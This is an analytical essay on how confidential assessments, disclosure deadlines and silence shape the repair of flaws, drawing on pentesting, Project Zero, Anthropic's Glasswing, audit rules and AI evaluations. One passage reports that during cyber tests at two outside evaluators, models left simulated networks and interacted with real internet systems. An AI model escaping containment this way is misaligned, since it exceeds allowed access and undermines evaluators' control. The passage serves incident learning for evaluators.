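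According to the Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2025*, the median time to repair serious findings fell from 112 days in 2017 to 37 days in 2024. Organisations with more than 5,000 employees took 61 days, and those with 100 or fewer took 27.

Testers rated 32 percent of their findings in AI and language-model applications as high risk, compared with 12 percent across all tests. Clients resolved only 38 percent of these high-risk findings, up from 21 percent a year earlier but still the lowest share for any type of test. One possible reason for the low rate is that many companies build their applications on models they do not control and cannot retrain.

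Senior managers do not always know how slow the repairs are. In the survey, 57 percent of top executives believed their organisation consistently met its repair deadlines, but only 15 percent of the people doing the work agreed. A board that hears about a penetration test only from executives may therefore think repairs are going better than they are, even if the testers reported everything.

Cobalt has an interest in these results, since it sells the continuous testing that the report associates with faster repair. Companies that pay for tests and record their repairs are also probably more careful than most. With those caveats, the data show that many companies repair serious flaws without any publicity. A company bears much of the damage from a break-in itself, so repair is worthwhile, as the earlier example predicts. The data cannot show how many of the remaining flaws the companies would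 have repaired under a threat of publication.

### A deadline for the supplier

A flaw in widely used software is a harder case because the supplier may prefer to delay the repair. The supplier pays for the repair, while attacks harm its customers. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure addresses this delay by keeping the finding private for only a limited time.

The best-known version is the *90+30 policy* of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in software made by Google and others. After Project Zero reports a flaw, the supplier has 90 days to release a patch, which is a corrected version of the software. If the supplier meets that deadline, Project Zero publishes the technical details 30 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it. For example, a flaw patched on day 47 becomes public on day 77. If there is no patch by day 90, Project Zero publishes the details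 anyway.

The policy has some exceptions. A supplier that expects to finish a fix within another 14 days can ask for a grace period, and publication then moves to day 120. If attackers are already using the flaw, the supplier has 7 days instead of 90.

Project Zero can obtain software and test it independently, unlike METR and Transluce, which depend on the supplier for access. A supplier therefore cannot stop Project Zero from publishing by refusing to cooperate.

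In July 2025 Project Zero began publishing a short notice within about a week of each report to a supplier. The notice names the supplier and the product and gives the dates of the report and the deadline, but no technical details (Willis, 2025). Companies that build the product into their own devices can then prepare for a patch before it arrives. An AI assessor could similarly announce that it had reported a serious finding to a developer, without explaining how to exploit it.

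Readers can use these notices to track individual flaws. As of November 3, 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page listed 46 flaws from this year whose 90-day deadline had passed. Suppliers had resolved 37 on time and 3 late, and 6 remained open. Five of those six were in Google's own products, so Google does not seem to meet the deadline more reliably than other suppliers do.

Suppliers did worse in the 2025 list, taking more than 90 days to repair roughly a third of the flaws in Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025*, which begins with flaws reported in June of that year. The slowest repairs took about 200 days and were again in a Google product. In both years, the share of flaws repaired within 90 days was below the 97.7 percent that Project Zero reported when it revised its policy for 2020, according to Security Magazine's *Google announces Project Zero's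 full 90 day disclosure policy*.

Such a record does not prove that the deadline caused the repairs, because suppliers might have repaired many of the flaws anyway. Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang tested this more directly in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010). They used records from CERT, a centre that passes reports of flaws to suppliers, and from the security site SecurityFocus to compare how soon suppliers patched flaws that were already public and flaws that were still private.

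Publishing a flaw made a supplier that had not yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment. For example, if suppliers had a 1 percent chance of releasing a patch each day while a flaw was secret, half of such flaws would still have no patch after 69 days. If publication raised the daily chance to 2.5 percent, half would still have no patch after about 27 days. Suppliers also responded faster to severe flaws, and suppliers of open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse, were faster than others.

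The published flaws were not a random sample, so they may have been more urgent in ways the data did not capture. Publishing a flaw before a patch is available also gives attackers a head start. A deadline is meant to keep most of the pressure on the supplier with less risk, since the supplier knows that publication is coming and can finish the patch first.

### When finding outruns fixing

A deadline helps when the supplier has the staff to make the repair but no reason to hurry. In 2026 AI created the opposite problem for many open-source projects, which had too few people to make urgent repairs. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April, gives selected organisations access to its most capable models to find flaws in important software. Anthropic also uses the models itself and reports flaws to maintainers, the people, often volunteers, who look after open-source projects.

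*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), an article in Infosecurity Magazine, reports an analysis of Anthropic's public ledger by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck. Garrity counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Anthropic had yet to report another 193.

The figure of 217 understates the repairs. On the same date, November 2, Anthropic (2026) counted 629 patched flaws out of 5,087 reported, or about 12 percent. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the count of 629 includes every flaw for which a maintainer has released a patch, while the count of 217 includes only those marked "fixed" in the ledger. Neither figure covers what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly repaired in their own products. VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities, which may help explain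 its harsh tone.

The backlog of unpatched flaws is large and has grown. In May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches, according to a statement reproduced in Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026). The share with a patch has since doubled from 6 to 12 percent, but the number without one has risen from about 1,500 to about 4,500. This is partly because many maintainers had had little time to act. Nearly two-thirds of the entries in the ledger were less than two months old, based on figures in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

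The delay begins before maintainers are told about a flaw. By November, Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 94 percent of those as real. Anthropic acknowledged in October that it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings" (*Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026). Some confirmed flaws were still unreported in November because nobody had the capacity to report them.

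Anthropic sends unreviewed findings directly to maintainers who ask for them. This can shorten the queue, but the maintainers then have to do the checking. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities, 6 were minor and 9 were still undecided. Handling reports in confidence also takes work, and a small project can run out of time for it. Since late October, curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only in public, because of what the project called an "avalanche" of reports from all sources.

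Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the deadline for flaws it reports on or after January 1, 2027. The limit will fall from 90 days to 30 for critical and high-severity flaws and to 45 for the rest, with possible extensions. Anthropic also promises to try to agree on a sustainable pace with a project's maintainer before sending large numbers of findings.

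The two promises conflict. A shorter deadline leaves less time for others to discover the same flaw, which VulnCheck thinks already happens while reports wait, because the ledger marked 1,654 entries as duplicates. Pacing the reports protects the maintainer's time but leaves some users exposed to flaws that only Anthropic and its reviewers know about. Neither promise reduces the work of repairing a flaw. If a volunteer has ten hours a week and the reports need forty, publication will expose more flaws than the volunteer can fix, unless someone also supplies tested patches or pays for help.

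A patch protects only the users who install it. The median time organisations took to patch vulnerabilities grew by 11 days in the past year, according to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026*, a security company's summary of a yearly study of data breaches.

Anthropic's ledger offers a useful way to keep a finding private and still prove later that it has not been altered. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a code computed from the text. Changing one word changes the code, and nobody can practically work out the text from the code alone. When the details come out, anyone can recompute the code and check that it matches the published one. An AI assessor could do the same with its private report to a developer. If they later disagreed about its contents, the assessor could publish the report, provided its contract allowed that, and prove that the text had not changed.

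### Twelve months for audit firms

American law gives audit firms a different kind of deadline. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the inspection body that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created, writes a report on each inspection. The public part covers mistakes in particular audits without naming the clients. Criticisms of the firm's quality controls, such as how it trains staff and supervises its partners, stay private for at least 12 months. If the firm addresses them to the board's satisfaction within that time, they stay private permanently; otherwise, the board publishes them.

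| Arrangement | If the company makes the repair in time | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | The finding stays private | The finding stays private |
| Project Zero | Google publishes 30 days after the patch | Google publishes after 90 days |
| PCAOB quality-control criticism | The criticism stays private | The board publishes it |

In the earlier example, the PCAOB's rule would keep the threat of publication that makes a developer pay 20 for a repair, but a developer that made the repair would lose no reputation. It would therefore have less reason to resist inspection than if every finding were published. The rule works for auditors partly because they cannot refuse inspection, whereas most AI developers can still refuse a test.

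The board first carried out this threat against one of the four largest firms in October 2011, when it published criticisms of Deloitte from a 2007 inspection. In *PCAOB Quality Control Inspection Reports and Auditor Reputation* (2014), Albert Nagy found that audit firms lost market share after the board published criticisms of their quality controls. Clients evidently learned something from the criticisms that they had not known or taken seriously.

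It is less clear that publicity improves audits. Jeff Boone, Inder Khurana and K. K. Raman (2015) studied a public disciplinary order, separate from the 12-month rule, that the board issued against Deloitte in December 2007. Over the next three years, Deloitte found it harder to keep and attract clients, and its fees grew more slowly. Yet the researchers found little difference in audit quality between Deloitte and its large rivals before or after the order.

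Under the rule, researchers can read the criticisms only of firms that failed to satisfy the board, so they cannot easily tell whether the firms that succeeded solved serious problems or minor ones. Outsiders have to rely on the board's judgement that a repair was good enough. Publication can also come late. The board's report on Deloitte was more than three years old when the criticisms appeared, because the 12-month limit applies only to the firm's response and the board has no deadline for its decision.

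An AI contract could copy the rule by releasing a finding if the developer had not dealt with it within a set period. The closest term in the contract excerpts OpenAI published in 2025 lifts confidentiality from most information after two years, whether or not OpenAI has repaired anything. If release depended on repair, someone other than the developer would need to judge the repair, as the PCAOB does for auditors and a tester does in a retest.

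### What breach investigators leave unwritten

Knowing about a repaired flaw can still help other companies, which may have the same one. The organisations in Project Glasswing at first worked under confidentiality agreements they had asked for, according to Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens*. Anthropic relaxed the terms after complaints, including a letter from the American congressman Josh Gottheimer, that secrecy could hinder the defence of other systems. Partners may now share findings with other companies, government agencies, maintainers, journalists and the public, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*.

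Sharing a finding is much harder when it could make a company lose a lawsuit. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) examines what American companies do after a cyberattack, based on 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, investigators, insurers, regulators and others. A company that discovers a break-in often calls a lawyer first, and the lawyer hires the technical investigators. American law protects documents prepared for an expected lawsuit and communications made to obtain legal advice, so the company can try to keep the investigators' report from its opponents in court.

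A 2020 court ruling involving the bank Capital One made this protection look unreliable. A year earlier, thieves had taken the personal data of 100 million of its customers. The bank and its law firm hired the security company Mandiant, which wrote a report on how the attackers got in, which defences failed and what the bank should change. Mandiant sent the report to the law firm, which passed it to the bank's lawyers, board and some technical staff. When customers sued, a federal court ordered the bank to hand the report over.

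The court held that the report served mainly a business purpose, because the bank had not shown that the report would have looked much different without a lawsuit. Capital One already had a contract with Mandiant before the attack, and the court also pointed to how many technical staff and managers had received the report. To avoid the same ruling, a company would hire investigators who did not know its systems and show the results to as few employees as possible, which several of the lawyers interviewed had come to recommend.

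Many lawyers went further and avoided written reports. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5 percent of cases. When lawyers did want one, almost all helped draft it. One told investigators to use no adjectives or adverbs. A former investigator recalled spending two or three days arguing with lawyers who did not want the report to mention that a particular server was vulnerable.

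The lawyers worried most about recommendations. If a report lists nine improvements and the company makes three, a later victim can argue that one of the other six would have stopped the attack. They therefore asked investigators to give recommendations orally or leave them out.

Many lawyers thought oral advice was enough, but most investigators disagreed. It is impractical to read out thousands of internet addresses that a company should block, and the employee who hears the advice may leave before the work is finished. Without a document, technical staff also find it harder to persuade managers to pay for repairs. Lawyers were more willing to allow a written report when the company's security had been good, so the worst failures were the least likely to be documented.

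Outsiders learned even less, because lawyers often refused to give written findings to insurers, regulators and the police for fear that sharing them would end the legal protection. An insurer that sees hundreds of break-ins could work out which defences prevent them, but not if its clients withhold the causes.

This affected penetration tests less, according to Schwarcz and colleagues. Most lawyers accepted that they could rarely shield a test done before an attack, and most people interviewed thought the benefits of testing easily outweighed the legal risk. Some lawyers still softened alarming language, and one asked the testers to leave a particularly bad report as a draft.

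Interviews can show how a practice works but not how common it is, and firms that handle many cases for insurers were heavily represented in the sample. The results could also mean either that confidentiality prevents learning or that unreliable confidentiality does, since several lawyers stopped asking for reports only after the Capital One decision. Schwarcz and colleagues partly accept both explanations. They propose protecting an investigation whether or not a lawyer runs it, so that investigators can write freely, and requiring the company to disclose specific evidence about how the attack happened. Aviation similarly combines protected reports from pilots with public investigations of accidents.

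A court can also override an AI assessor's confidentiality clause, so a developer's lawyers would have the same reason to keep unwelcome recommendations out of the assessor's report.

### How AI companies respond to outside findings

No record of repairs comparable to Cobalt's or Project Zero's exists for AI companies. The closest is *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports, dated March 2023 to August 2026, from government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

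Most of the findings did not call for a response from a particular company. The researchers identified 211 unfavourable findings that concerned a named model or developer and described what might be a credible hazard under the developers' own safety policies. Of these, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. The researchers then searched for a public statement in which the company described a specific and proportionate measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and attributed it to the finding.

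The study found no such statement for 154 of the 179. Governments and other policymakers did not make up for this. The study documented some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

Companies may have acted on some or all of the other 154 serious findings, so the total they acted on could be anywhere from 25 to 179. A developer may have repaired a flaw without announcing it, or announced the repair without crediting the evaluator. Confidentiality agreements make both more likely, and companies rarely have a reason to advertise a weakness they have removed. The study also covers only published findings, so it leaves out purely private testing, where repair may be more common because the developer asked for the test.

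The width of that range is itself a problem. A penetration tester can repeat the attack after a repair, and a phone maker can see from Project Zero's page that a patch is late. But a reader of an AI model's evaluation usually can't tell whether the flaw is still there, especially if the developer has since replaced the model. The Belfer Center study compares AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommends formal procedures for companies to respond to findings and for others to verify the repairs. OpenAI voluntarily published such a response for gpt-oss, describing the advice it received and giving reasons for each rejection.

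Companies have been quicker to share some lessons about the tests themselves. On August 4, OpenAI (2026) published a notice about incidents at two outside evaluators, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the firm Irregular. Both were testing how well models could carry out cyberattacks, with some of the usual safeguards reduced. In both cases, models left the simulated networks and interacted with real systems on the internet. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access without fully explaining to the models how they could use it, while Irregular had left a connection open by mistake.

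OpenAI published this notice one day after the institute told it about the incident and six days after it heard from Irregular. The notice gives the causes and the steps taken to contain the activity, which is enough for another evaluator to check its own tests for the same weaknesses. Models from other developers were also involved, so a private report to OpenAI alone would not have reached other companies with the same problem. An evaluator that works for several developers is well placed to notice such patterns, but it can share them only if its contracts allow it.

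OpenAI had less to lose from this disclosure than from a finding that its own safeguards had failed, because the main faults were in the evaluators' arrangements and the models were not running as they do for customers. The notice is therefore weak evidence that the company would be as open about its own failures. Some of the measures in the notice were also still only plans. OpenAI promised to review how it approves risky tests and to bring together evaluators, government institutes and other developers to agree on safer practices. Irregular was preparing a paper on containing models during cyber tests.

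## What outsiders can infer from silence and selective publication

Companies rarely publish notices like OpenAI's, so outsiders often have to judge an AI developer partly by what it leaves out. Sometimes they can do this well. Economists showed in the early 1980s that a company may gain nothing by hiding a bad result, because outsiders can infer it from the company's silence, an effect called unravelling. But unravelling requires outsiders to know that a result exists, and confidential assessments often keep them from knowing. If it did work for AI assessments, there would be little need to force anyone to publish.

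### Why silence can give a company away

Suppose an assessor has tested one model from each of four developers, and the models scored 20, 40, 60 and 80 for safety. Customers will pay a price equal to the score they expect. They know that every developer has a score, but they don't know the scores themselves. A developer may publish its score or stay silent, but it cannot lie.

Suppose four developers have assessment scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80, and customers know these scores but not which developer has which. If all four stay silent, customers expect the average, 50, from each. The developers with 60 and 80 can do better by publishing. Once they do, customers know that the two silent developers have 20 and 40 and expect 30 from each, so the developer with 40 publishes too. Customers can then work out that the last developer has 20, even if it stays silent.

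The argument holds even without competitors. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a single seller of boxed apples. Buyers know that a box can hold from 0 to 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. If the seller promises at least six on the label, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If there is no label, they expect an empty box. Grossman was particularly interested in new products, which often have only one seller and are unfamiliar to buyers. If his conditions hold, a duty to disclose adds nothing to a law against lying.

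In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for a salesman and a buyer, and described the buyer's attitude as "extreme skepticism". He also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that everything else is no better than the worst fact reported. By this reasoning, if a developer ran 20 tests and published only the five best scores, the lowest of which was 80, readers should assume the other 15 scores were 80 or less, but they can do so only if they know there were 20 tests.

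Grossman also considered products whose quality is too costly to describe or check. A buyer may be unable to judge how well a factory built a car but can see when it breaks down. A full warranty can then replace disclosure, and buyers treat anything less as a sign that the seller is hiding something. An AI developer that wanted to keep its test results secret could similarly promise to pay for a specified kind of failure. This would work if a coding tool deleted a customer's files, but not if the failure caused a disaster that cost more than the developer could pay.

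Unravelling depends on strong assumptions. Milgrom acknowledged that in his model the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know," which outsiders can almost never do with an AI company.

### When outsiders do not know whether a result exists

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without helping competitors. One of his answers was that investors cannot tell whether a silent manager has any information to disclose. Smith sets out the mathematics in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*.

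In the example, suppose there is only an even chance that an assessor has tested any given developer's model, and an untested developer cannot prove that it has no score. Customers expect 50, on average, from untested developers. Developers with scores of 20 and 40 can now hide among them. Half of all developers are untested, and another quarter have a low score and hide it, so customers expect the following from a silent developer:

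(0.5 × 50 + 0.25 × 30) / 0.75 ≈ 43

A developer with a score of 20 therefore gains 23 by staying silent, and one with a score of 40 gains 3. Untested developers lose 7, although they have no score to hide. Developers with scores of 60 or 80 still publish.

If the chance of a test is 90 percent, the only tested developers that stay silent are those with a result of 20, and customers expect about 29 from a silent developer. Smith shows that, in general, the more likely a company is to have no result, the more bad results stay hidden, although a company whose result is at least average always publishes. In *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, Dye finds that companies withhold less as investors become more likely to learn whether a company has information. Outsiders therefore benefit from learning that a test took place even if they never see the result.

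Earnings forecasts offer some evidence of how often silence conceals information. Bertomeu, Ma and Marinovic, in *How often do managers withhold information?*, estimate that managers who have information withhold it 17 percent of the time, and that managers who stay silent have information 24 percent of the time. In about 35 of every 100 cases, some obstacle such as a lack of information prevents a forecast. Managers withhold information in about 11 of the other 65 cases, so about 11 of the 46 silences, or 24 percent, conceal information.

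By these estimates, most managers who stay silent are not hiding anything, and strategic withholding raises investors' uncertainty about earnings by only 3 percent. But the estimates depend on a model of how managers behave, and Smith questions whether a company could lack useful information about its own earnings. He also notes that managers release bad news more often than such models predict, perhaps because they want a reputation for openness or fear lawsuits. An AI developer that keeps its assessments secret has less reason to worry about its reputation or lawsuits, because outsiders don't know there was anything to report.

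### When publishing is costly

Publishing can cost a company money or help its rivals. In the original example, where every developer has a score, if publication costs 5, the developers with 40, 60 and 80 still publish. If it costs 45, nobody does, because even the developer with 80 would keep only 35, less than the 50 it receives when everyone is silent.

If publishing costs 15, the outcome depends on what customers expect. If they take silence to mean a score of 20, the developer that scored 40 publishes and keeps 25. If they take it to mean 30, that developer stays silent and receives 30. Either expectation proves correct. Smith proves that when two such outcomes are possible, no company is worse off in the one with more silence. Companies therefore share an interest in customers regarding silence as normal.

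According to Richarson (2001), Robert Verrecchia showed in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) that a higher fixed cost of publishing raises the standard a result must reach before a company will publish it. He later showed that the standard falls when the information is more precise, because withholding precise information does a company more harm. Silence after a rigorous assessment should therefore worry outsiders more than silence after a casual one, provided they know which kind the company had.

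Silence is also harder to interpret because a company may lose more by publishing good news than bad. Smith distinguishes news that discourages competitors, such as a breakthrough they can't copy, from news that attracts them, such as strong demand for a product anyone can make, which a company may want to hide. Smith also describes a model by Alfred Wagenhofer in which companies sometimes publish only middling results. Readers of METR's report on Anthropic can't assume that every redaction hides bad news, because Anthropic's stated worry is that the details would help other developers go faster.

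### When readers are too trusting

Even where every company has a result and can publish it for free, readers have to draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, used a laboratory game to test whether people do. One player, the sender, sees a secret number from 1 to 5 and must either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. The other player, the receiver, then guesses the number. The receiver earns more the closer the guess is, while the sender earns more the higher the guess is, whatever the number.

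Senders revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. Unravelling should have been complete, because receivers knew that the sender had seen the number and revealing it was free. Every sender with a 2 or more should have revealed it, and receivers should have treated silence as a 1.

Jin and colleagues asked both players what they expected the other to do. Senders who expected trusting guesses withheld more, and their expectations were accurate on average, so they were not simply making mistakes. Suppose a receiver always responds to silence by guessing 3, the average of all five numbers. A sender with a 1 or a 2 then does better by saying nothing. The withheld numbers average 1.5, so the receiver guesses twice as high as it should.

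The excessive trust appeared when receivers did not get repeated feedback. A hospital that buys an AI model from a silent developer may also lack feedback, because it may never learn what the developer knew. A laboratory game for small sums can't show how carefully a hospital or a regulator would read an assessment, and professionals may be warier. Still, markets full of professionals may make the same mistake. *The Dog that Did Not Bark* presents a model in which share prices do not fully reflect what a company's silence implies, so companies face less market pressure to disclose and disclose less. The paper tests this idea on companies that do or do not give earnings guidance.

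In the example with four developers, if customers always expect 50 from a silent developer, the developers with 20 and 40 can stay silent indefinitely. Even if these customers know that a test took place, someone they trust, such as a regulator or a journalist, would still have to explain what the missing result probably means.

### Choosing among assessors

A company can also mislead readers by publishing one honest report and withholding another. In *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009), Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp offer a theory of how credit ratings could become inflated even if every agency is honest. In their model, the issuer of a security can see ratings from several agencies and publish only the most favourable.

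Rating agencies largely agree on simple securities, so shopping around gains the issuer little. Their ratings of complex securities differ, and the best of several is usually too high. Suppose an AI model deserves a score of 50, and each assessor is equally likely to give it 40 or 60. One assessor's score is right on average. If the developer hires two and publishes the higher score, it has a three-in-four chance of publishing 60, and the average published score is 55. With three assessors, the average is 57.5. If assessors erred by 2 points instead of 10, the best of two would average 51.

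Skreta and Veldkamp conclude that more competition among agencies makes the problem worse. Letting investors commission the ratings would reduce the bias, but the market for ratings might then collapse. The small number of AI assessors limits shopping for now. But their judgements, such as whether a model would deceive its developer, are at least as complex as valuing a security, and there will be more assessors to choose from as consulting firms enter the field.

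No assessor in this example has done anything wrong, so checking each one's honesty would not reveal the bias. Readers can correct for it by subtracting 5 from the published score, but they have no reason to do so unless they know that two assessors examined the model.

### A silent exit in numbers

The same ignorance affects assessments that companies may leave silently, as METR allowed in its pilot.

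Suppose three in ten companies have a serious problem. An assessor invites half of all companies, chosen at random, and all those invited begin the assessment. Companies with a problem then drop out with probability 0.8, and the others with probability 0.1. The table shows what happens to 200 companies.

| What happened | Serious problem | No serious problem | Chance of a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
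| Stayed, and appears in the report | 6 | 63 | 9% |
| Started and left | 24 | 7 | 77% |
| Received no invitation | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| Absent from the report, reason unknown | 54 | 77 | 41% |

If outsiders can see that a company has left the assessment, the chance that it has a serious problem rises from 30 to 77 percent. If exits are hidden, outsiders see only that the company is missing from the report. They can't distinguish the 31 companies that left from the 100 that the assessor never invited, so the chance rises only to 41 percent. A customer that refuses to buy from any company with more than a 50 percent chance of a serious problem would avoid all 31 if exits were visible, but none of them if exits were hidden.

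Silent exit also harms companies that were never invited to the assessment. They have a 30 percent chance of a problem, but outsiders have to assume 41 percent, much as Dye's untested companies are harmed by the silence of others.

The loss of information depends on what share of companies the assessor invites. If it invites nine in ten, absence alone raises the chance to 65 percent. If it invites one in ten, absence raises it only to 32 percent. There are so few frontier AI developers that readers can often guess which ones an assessor would approach, so a hidden exit from a large assessment may be easier to detect than the example suggests. A company that hires an assessor to assess it alone can leave without readers noticing its absence.

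Making exits visible would probably change how likely companies are to leave. Some companies with a problem would stay to avoid suspicion, and the assessor could then examine them. Others would refuse to start, as the economics of testing suggests. Visible exits would also unfairly harm the seven companies that left without a serious problem, one of which might have left over a dispute about staff time.

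### The facts outsiders need

Outsiders would regain most of their ability to draw conclusions from silence if three facts about each assessment were published: that it began, what it was meant to cover and, if it stopped early, who ended it. Publishing these facts would not reveal any findings.

A notice published at the start of an assessment lets readers distinguish companies that left from companies that never took part. In the table, the combined figure of 41 percent then splits back into 77 percent for companies that left and 30 percent for those that never took part. The notice should also name the assessor, so that readers can count how many assessors a developer has hired. It would resemble Project Zero's early notices about software flaws.

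An assessment's scope has to be public from the start, because a company could otherwise narrow it after seeing the results. If a notice lists cyberattacks, biological weapons, deception and internal monitoring, and the report covers only the first three, readers can ask about the fourth. They can also apply Milgrom's rule and assume that the missing part is no better than the worst part they can see. Broad headings are enough, and they need not disclose an unreleased model's name or abilities.

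Readers also need to know who ended an assessment, because some assessments stop for reasons unrelated to any serious problem. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the assessor runs out of staff and stops before the company has decided whether to leave. If outsiders know only that the assessment ended early, the chance of a serious problem is 56 percent. If they know that the company ended it, the chance is again 77 percent. If they know that the assessor ended it for lack of staff, the chance stays at 30 percent, and a company without a serious problem avoids undue suspicion. An assessor that leaves because the company refused it evidence should be free to say so. Otherwise, a company could force the assessor out by withholding evidence and let outsiders blame the assessor for leaving.

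These facts would also let outsiders see when an assessment was finished but its report was never published, which matters where the company must approve the text, as in OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts. They would not show how serious a problem was, and a company that suspects trouble could still decline before the work begins. In an industry-wide assessment, the assessor could make such refusals visible by publishing the list of companies it invited.

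## Sustainability consulting and certificates that rest on private reports

Some companies publish a grade or certificate but keep the report behind it private. This is common in the environmental, social and governance (ESG) field. An ESG rating grades a company on matters such as its emissions, its treatment of workers and how its board supervises managers. A certificate means only that a factory or company met a standard when an auditor examined it.

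A certificate gives outsiders far less information than the report would. Suppose auditors score companies from 0 to 100, every score is equally common, and every company with at least 60 receives the same certificate. A customer who sees only the certificate expects a score of 80, which helps a company that scored 61 and hurts one that scored 99. The higher-scoring company could publish its report. If customers care about more than the certificate, the others would then have to publish theirs too, because customers would assume that companies that didn't had lower scores, a process called unravelling.

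A firm that grades a company may also sell it advice on earning a better grade. If the firm then gives a low grade, it admits that its advice failed and may lose the client. Outsiders who cannot read the report have little chance of telling whether a good grade reflects the company's conduct or the firm's interest in keeping the business. Payment, incompetence and confidentiality can each make a certificate misleading, but most of the evidence concerns payment and incompetence.

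### Commercial ties and ESG ratings

Two takeovers in 2019 made it possible to test whether payment affects ratings. Moody's bought a majority stake in the ESG rating agency Vigeo Eiris, and S&P bought the ESG rating business of RobecoSAM. Moody's and S&P are credit rating agencies, which grade borrowers on how likely they are to repay. Investors pay for most ESG ratings, but borrowers pay for their own credit ratings. After the takeovers, many companies that Vigeo Eiris and RobecoSAM rated were therefore paying clients of the new owners.

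*Do Commercial Ties Influence ESG Ratings?* (Li, Lou and Zhang, 2024) used more than 25,000 ratings to compare these clients with other companies before and after the takeovers, with three other agencies' ratings as a benchmark. The clients' ESG ratings rose by about 17 percent of a standard deviation. If ratings follow a bell curve, that would move a company from the middle of the ranking past about 7 percent of its peers. The rise was larger for companies that did more business with the credit rating agency.

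After the takeovers, the ratings became worse at predicting later news about the companies' ESG conduct. This suggests favouritism rather than better information from the credit analysts. Both sides benefited, as the clients issued more green bonds, which raise money for environmental projects, and the agencies kept more of their credit rating business. Li and colleagues did not establish how the bias arose. A parent company could have given direct orders, or analysts could have absorbed a culture of pleasing clients and used their discretion to favour them.

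The inflation was weaker for companies that disclosed more about their own ESG performance, possibly because outsiders could more easily notice an undeserved rating. This is only weak evidence that confidentiality contributes to inflation, since companies choose how much to disclose, and those with good records may both disclose more and have less need of an inflated rating.

The study also provides no direct evidence about consulting, because the business at stake was credit ratings. *Navigating New Waters* considers the trade-off between knowledge and independence at Deloitte China, which gives ESG ratings to some of its own audit clients. Deloitte China was the only accounting firm the paper's authors knew of that offered such ratings.

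A rating agency can also have a conflict of interest when it sells the company nothing. Tang, Yan and Yao (2025) found in *The Determinants of ESG Ratings* that companies that share a major shareholder with the agency tend to receive higher ratings. After a change in the agency's ownership created such a link, the agency raised the company's rating.

### What factory auditors record

Clothing and electronics brands hire auditors to check whether their suppliers' factories follow rules on wages, working hours, child labour and safety. The brand typically reads the report, while shoppers learn at most that audits take place.

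*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 such audits at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One large auditing company carried out the audits between 2004 and 2009 and recorded an average of 6.5 violations per audit. The study compared audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories cannot explain the results.

| Difference between audits | Change in violations recorded |
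|---|---|
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the brand | −0.6 |
| An auditor on the team had audited the factory before | −0.3 |
| The best-trained auditor had taken seven more courses | +1.0 |
| The team was all female, instead of all male | +0.35 |
| The team was mixed, instead of all male | Almost +0.5 |
| The visit was unannounced | +0.2 (could be chance) |

Who paid for the audit mattered, but the effect was much smaller than in the Gujarat reform, which also changed who chose and checked the auditors. One likely reason is that the brands usually decided which factories to audit, even when the factories paid. The auditors' training mattered at least as much as who paid. Experience also helped, though each additional year added less. A graduate degree made no clear difference.

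These figures count the violations that auditors recorded. Nobody repeated the inspections, as the engineers did in Gujarat, so a longer list could in principle come from a fussier auditor rather than a more accurate one. The count also gives every violation the same weight, whether it is a locked emergency exit or an unmarked aisle, so a factory with two violations may be more dangerous than one with ten. A brand can see the difference by reading the report, but a total or a certificate doesn't show it.

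The audits offer some support for private reports. Compared with a factory's first audit, its second recorded 0.9 fewer violations, its third 2.2 fewer and its fourth 2.8 fewer. A brand can take its orders elsewhere, so factories had a strong reason to correct what its auditors found, even if nobody else read the report. But managers may also have learned what to hide. In *Beyond Symbolic Responses to Private Politics*, Hugill, Short and Toffel (2016) link improvement to particular conditions, so monitoring does not reliably produce it.

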